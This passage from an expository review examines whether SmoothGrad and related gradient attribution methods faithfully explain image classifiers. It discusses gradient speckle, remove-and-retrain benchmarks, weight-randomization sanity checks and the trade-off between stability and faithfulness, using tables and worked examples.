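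*An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) comes close to asserting the second premise when it claims that SmoothGrad followed by thresholding removes the noisy parts of an explanation and keeps the important ones. Another reason it gives for preferring SmoothGrad is that the maps are closer to what people find meaningful, which is a different property from faithfulness.

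Neither premise mentions how large a change in the input the map is supposed to describe. Much of the disagreement turns on this.

### Fine detail that the network responds to

Many tiny gradients with no visible pattern can have a large combined effect. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image has a gradient of size g, with signs that look random. Moving every value by one grey level (1/255) in the direction of its gradient's sign raises the score by about 590g. Moving every value by the same amount in a random direction would typically change the score by only about 1.5g. The gradient map looks like speckle, but it gives the directions for an invisible change that is almost 400 times as effective as a random one. Adversarial examples exploit this sensitivity.

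The first premise is therefore false as a general claim about sensitivity. It may still hold for ordinary decisions, because a network can be sensitive to a pattern that natural images hardly contain. Muzellec and colleagues' filtering experiment supports this reading, because the gradient predicted the output's response to small changes almost as well after its fine detail was removed. Some of that detail also appears in untrained networks, so it cannot all result from learning.

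*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (ICCV 2025) examines whether the speckle is noise or a structural property of the network, and measures the fine detail in a map.

1. They replace each value in the map with its rank, so the size of the scores doesn't matter.
2. A Fourier transform splits the map into coarse and fine patterns.
3. Squaring the strength of each pattern and averaging over all directions gives the power S(ω) at each spatial frequency ω, scaled so that the total is 1.
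4. The expected frequency is EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω.

A row of four pixels with the values 1, 1, −1, −1 has an expected frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel. Rearranging them as 1, −1, 1, −1 doubles it to 0.5.

The paper then proves that, in images, where neighbouring pixels are usually similar, sharp changes in the network's output lead to more fine detail in the gradient map. ReLUs have sharp kinks, so rounding them off should give smoother maps. The researchers trained small convolutional networks that differed only in how closely their softplus units approximated ReLUs. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of ImageNette images, expected frequency rose on average as the units approached ReLUs.

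The experiment is good evidence that ReLUs contribute to the speckle in small networks, but the explanation is less certain for other networks. The theory replaces the network with a simpler mathematical model, and the researchers advise caution. Shattering should get worse with depth, but increasing the depth hardly changed the amount of fine detail, while batch normalisation increased it considerably. In vision transformers trained from scratch, the smooth GELU units gave a slightly higher expected frequency than ReLUs (0.248 against 0.239), the opposite of what the theory predicts.

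The main experiments stopped training at 60% to 80% validation accuracy to keep the networks comparable. When the researchers removed this limit on ImageNette, the networks with smoother units reached lower accuracy, which bears directly on the first premise. They interpret this as a result of limiting what the network can learn from high-frequency information. If so, some high-frequency detail helps with ordinary images too. But they note that ReLU networks have better-established starting weights, so the smoother networks may have trained less well for that reason instead.

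### The gap between the network and its blurred version

SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred function, which the paper calls a surrogate. It defines the explanation gap between a network f and a surrogate f̃ as

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

taken over the data. The plain gradient has no gap, because it uses f itself. For the ripple function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) with σ = 0.005, the squared difference between the slopes averages 50, although the original and blurred outputs are almost identical.

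Many explanation methods never construct their surrogate explicitly, so the researchers replace the gap with the absolute difference between the expected frequencies of the gradient and the explanation. The table gives these frequencies, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000, with the difference in brackets. The two small networks classify ImageNette images, and the others classify ImageNet images.

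| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.396 (0.007) |
| Small network, softplus | 0.202 | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.205 (0.003) |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.253 (0.010) |
| Vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 (0.001) | 0.221 (0.001) |

SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 27% in the small ReLU network, by about 6% in ResNet50 and by almost nothing in the transformer. The small softplus network's plain gradient was smoother than anything SmoothGrad could produce for the ReLU network and had no gap, but it belongs to a different network.

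The substitute measure can show that a map differs from the gradient, but not that the two agree. The expected frequency would stay the same if all the attribution moved from a dog to the sky beside it, or if every sign were reversed. The researchers list insensitivity to shifts and rotations among the measure's advantages, but this insensitivity is a serious weakness when judging faithfulness.

Even the exact gap measures attributions against the gradient at the input. In the saturated network y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), the gradient at (1, 1) is zero, so a map of zeros matches it perfectly, while the IG scores of 0.5 for each input do not. Because the gap measures how far a method departs from local sensitivity, a large gap does not count against a method meant to measure contribution.

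A different measure lets the tester choose the size of the change. Infidelity compares the change in output that an attribution φ predicts with the change that actually occurs:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I is a random change to the input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) tested SmoothGrad on MNIST with smoothing radii from 0.1 to 2.0. Infidelity first fell and then gradually rose, while the maps became steadily more stable. This is some of the more direct evidence that a moderate amount of smoothing can improve faithfulness and that too much reduces it.

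This pattern is expected because minimising squared prediction error over Gaussian changes is a least-squares problem, and Agarwal and colleagues showed that its solution is SmoothGrad. If the changes have standard deviation s, infidelity equals a constant plus s² times the squared distance between φ and the exact SmoothGrad map with σ = s. The best noise level is therefore the standard deviation the tester chose for the changes. The raw gradient has the lowest infidelity when the changes are very small, but a smoothed map does better when they are larger.

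Sarpong and Commey note that researchers using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Removing pixels and retraining

The benchmark ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests the conclusion of the argument more directly.

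1. Train a ResNet-50 and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

The better an attribution method ranks pixels by importance, the further accuracy should fall when the top-ranked pixels are removed and the network is retrained. Retraining is necessary because images with missing pixels are unlike those the original network was trained on. Removing a random 90% of the pixels lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5% without retraining, but retrained networks still reached 63.5%.

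Hooker and colleagues compared each method with a random ranking and with a Sobel filter, which detects edges without using the network. They used 25 steps and a black reference for IG, and 15 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and its variants. The table shows accuracy in percent after retraining on Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). On the intact images, accuracy was 66.7% for Birdsnap and 84.5% for Food 101.

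| Ranking | Birdsnap, 10% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed | Food 101, 10% removed | Food 101, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.1 | 38.1 | 80.7 | 68.4 |
| Sobel filter | 59.7 | 44.3 | 81.2 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 62.1 | 56.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| IG | 64.8 | 60.3 | 84.0 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.4 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 42.9 | 12.4 | 79.3 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 41.7 | 9.2 | 79.6 | 15.7 |

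Plain SmoothGrad and IG did worse than random, and SmoothGrad did worse than the single gradient it was supposed to improve. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad did far better than all the others. Results were similar on ImageNet at 90% removal, where accuracy was 63.5% for random, 68.2% for IG, 11.1% for SmoothGrad-squared and 10.4% for VarGrad.

Much of plain SmoothGrad's failure may come from the sign of its scores. The ranking placed large positive values first and large negative values last, so removing the top 90% of pixels left the tenth with the most negative scores. With only those pixels, accuracy on Birdsnap was 65.0%. When Hooker and colleagues instead kept only the highest-ranked tenth, accuracy was 64.6%, compared with 37% to 38% for a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking were therefore much more informative than a random sample of pixels.

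Squaring alone made a single gradient slightly better than random, and it ranks pixels in the same order as taking the absolute value. The published accuracies do not include a ranking by the absolute value of SmoothGrad's average, so we cannot tell from them how the usual unsigned SmoothGrad map would have done.

Taken at face value, the success of SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad contradicts the first premise, since both methods favour pixels whose gradients fluctuate.

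A remove-and-retrain test may not reliably show how faithful an attribution is, because the retrained network is not the one the attribution explains and can learn from features that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is gone. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the positions of the missing pixels give the new network extra cues, since a grey area in the shape of a bird, for example, still shows the bird's outline.

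ROAR also gives better scores to blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023; latest version a 2026 workshop paper), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing random pixels from bird photographs, neither of which uses the network.

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangular block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

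Scattered missing pixels are easy to fill in from their neighbours, but a large missing block can hide the whole bird. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. The shape of the removed area could therefore account for much of these two methods' lead over the others, but it is less likely to account for all of it. With 10% of pixels removed, SmoothGrad-squared lowered accuracy on Birdsnap by 17 percentage points more than random pixels did, while the random block in the other experiment lowered it by 10 points more than random pixels. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ. A block in the centre of every photograph would be a tougher control, since photographers tend to put the bird there.

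Song and colleagues then blurred finished attribution maps with a Gaussian filter, which cannot add information about the network. Blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant that tries to reduce such biases. Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD to evaluate networks with a smoothing block, so some of the gain they reported may reflect blurrier maps.

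A small example from Song and colleagues shows that ROAR can badly mismeasure faithfulness. An input consists of two coin flips, and the label is the result of the first. One explanation method marks whichever coin the model is supposed to rely on. Half the time this is the second coin, so removing the marked coin often leaves the label readable. Another method always marks the first coin, whatever the model does. This method contains no information about the model, but it gets a perfect score because removing the first coin always removes the label.

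The blurring result is slightly less damaging than the coin example. A blurred map contains no more information than the original, but it can rank pixels better. If a hundred neighbouring pixels are equally important and their scores contain independent errors, averaging them brings each score closer to the truth, so some of the 76 improvements may be genuine. This explanation does not apply to the random block, which had no information to recover.

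*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) repeated ROAR on CIFAR-10, and IG again scored poorly despite satisfying completeness. Given the later objections to ROAR, this result confirms that IG's scattered rankings score poorly on the test more than it shows how faithful they are.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A map that describes a trained network should change if the network loses what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested this by replacing a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and comparing the maps before and after. It also compared the maps of a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with those of a normally trained network.

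The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, and SmoothGrad changed substantially in the test with shuffled labels. The results for IG and gradient × input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomized several blocks of an Inception v3 network. The rank correlation between absolute scores also stayed high, but the correlation between signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

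Multiplying by the input explains the difference. Suppose an image has 20 ink pixels with value 1 and 80 background pixels with value 0, and the average gradients in two networks are independent random numbers. With a reference of zeros, IG gives every background pixel a score of exactly 0 in both networks. These 80 shared zeros alone raise the rank correlation between the absolute scores to about 0.98, even though the gradients are unrelated. The signed scores have an average correlation of 0. If both maps show a clear digit, its shape comes mostly from the input.

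Clear outlines can also come from the architecture. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" analysed a network with one random convolutional filter, ReLUs and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. This pattern is constant in an even area and changes at an edge, so the map traces the edges even though the network is untrained. How clear a map looks is therefore very weak evidence that it is faithful.

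Failing the randomization test is more informative than passing it. A method that seeded a random number generator with the weights would pass, though its maps would be useless. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer test to a new image classifier and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomization. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

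The test may also favour noisy methods. Suppose a fifth of a map's variance comes from a stable pattern and the rest is noise that changes completely with the weights. If the patterns before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.8, the whole maps have a correlation of only 0.16. Removing the noise would raise it to 0.8 and make the method look much less sensitive to the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) raises the related concern that random weights may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier. When the test was repeated in that paper, IG's rank correlation fell to nearly zero once the last layer was randomized, and added noise could explain part of that fall.

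*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the task and its data. In its experiments, different networks were trained to recognise different objects in images containing several, so a good map should highlight the object its network had learned. The plain gradient passed this version of the test, and so did guided backpropagation, which had failed the original. The paper concludes that such checks give no reason to prefer either method.

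### Stability and the constant map

Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that people expect similar inputs to have similar important features, which makes their desire for stable explanations understandable. He also cites evidence that users tend to believe an algorithm even when its explanations are wrong or random, so a stable, convincing map can increase trust even when that trust is unwarranted.

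In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang and colleagues measure the stability of an attribution g around an input x by the smallest λ for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every x′ within a distance δ of x.

Wang and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad has a smaller upper bound on λ than the plain gradient if σ exceeds √(δF/L), where F is the largest absolute output and L is the greatest rate of change near x. With F = 20, L = 10 and δ = 0.5, σ must exceed 1, the full range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1. This is a worst-case guarantee, but the results of their attacks on real networks mostly agree with it. The proof has a flaw for ReLU networks because its bound for the plain gradient cannot hold at a kink, where the gradient jumps over an arbitrarily small distance.

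They also propose a training method that penalises strong curvature in the loss, and report that it makes attributions more stable without significantly reducing accuracy. On smoother networks, an attack on one attribution method was also less likely to succeed against another. These experiments measure stability well because they compare a map with an altered version of itself, but they don't measure whether either map matches the network.

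A constant map has λ = 0, so no attack can change it, but it contains no information about the input and perhaps none about the network. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that minimising instability alone leads to this kind of trivial explanation.

SmoothGrad approaches this extreme as σ grows. The function f(x) = |x| has slope 1 for every positive x, but its smoothed slope at x = 0.5 depends heavily on σ.

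| Explanation | Fastest change in the score per unit of x | Score at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Unbounded, because of the jump at 0 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 8.0 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Constant map of 0 | 0 | 0 |

At σ = 0.1, smoothing removes the jump and barely reduces faithfulness at x = 0.5. At σ = 10, the score is very stable but almost unrelated to the slope. Stability and faithfulness conflict only beyond a certain amount of smoothing, which fits the MNIST experiment, where moderate smoothing improved both.

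An unstable map can be accurate, because a map of local sensitivity has to change wherever the gradient does. But if a change too small to see in a scan can rearrange the map, it may still be a poor explanation for a doctor who wants to know which part of the scan mattered. An engineer checking whether the network is safe has more reason to care about these abrupt changes, because they are a property of the network and enough smoothing would hide them.
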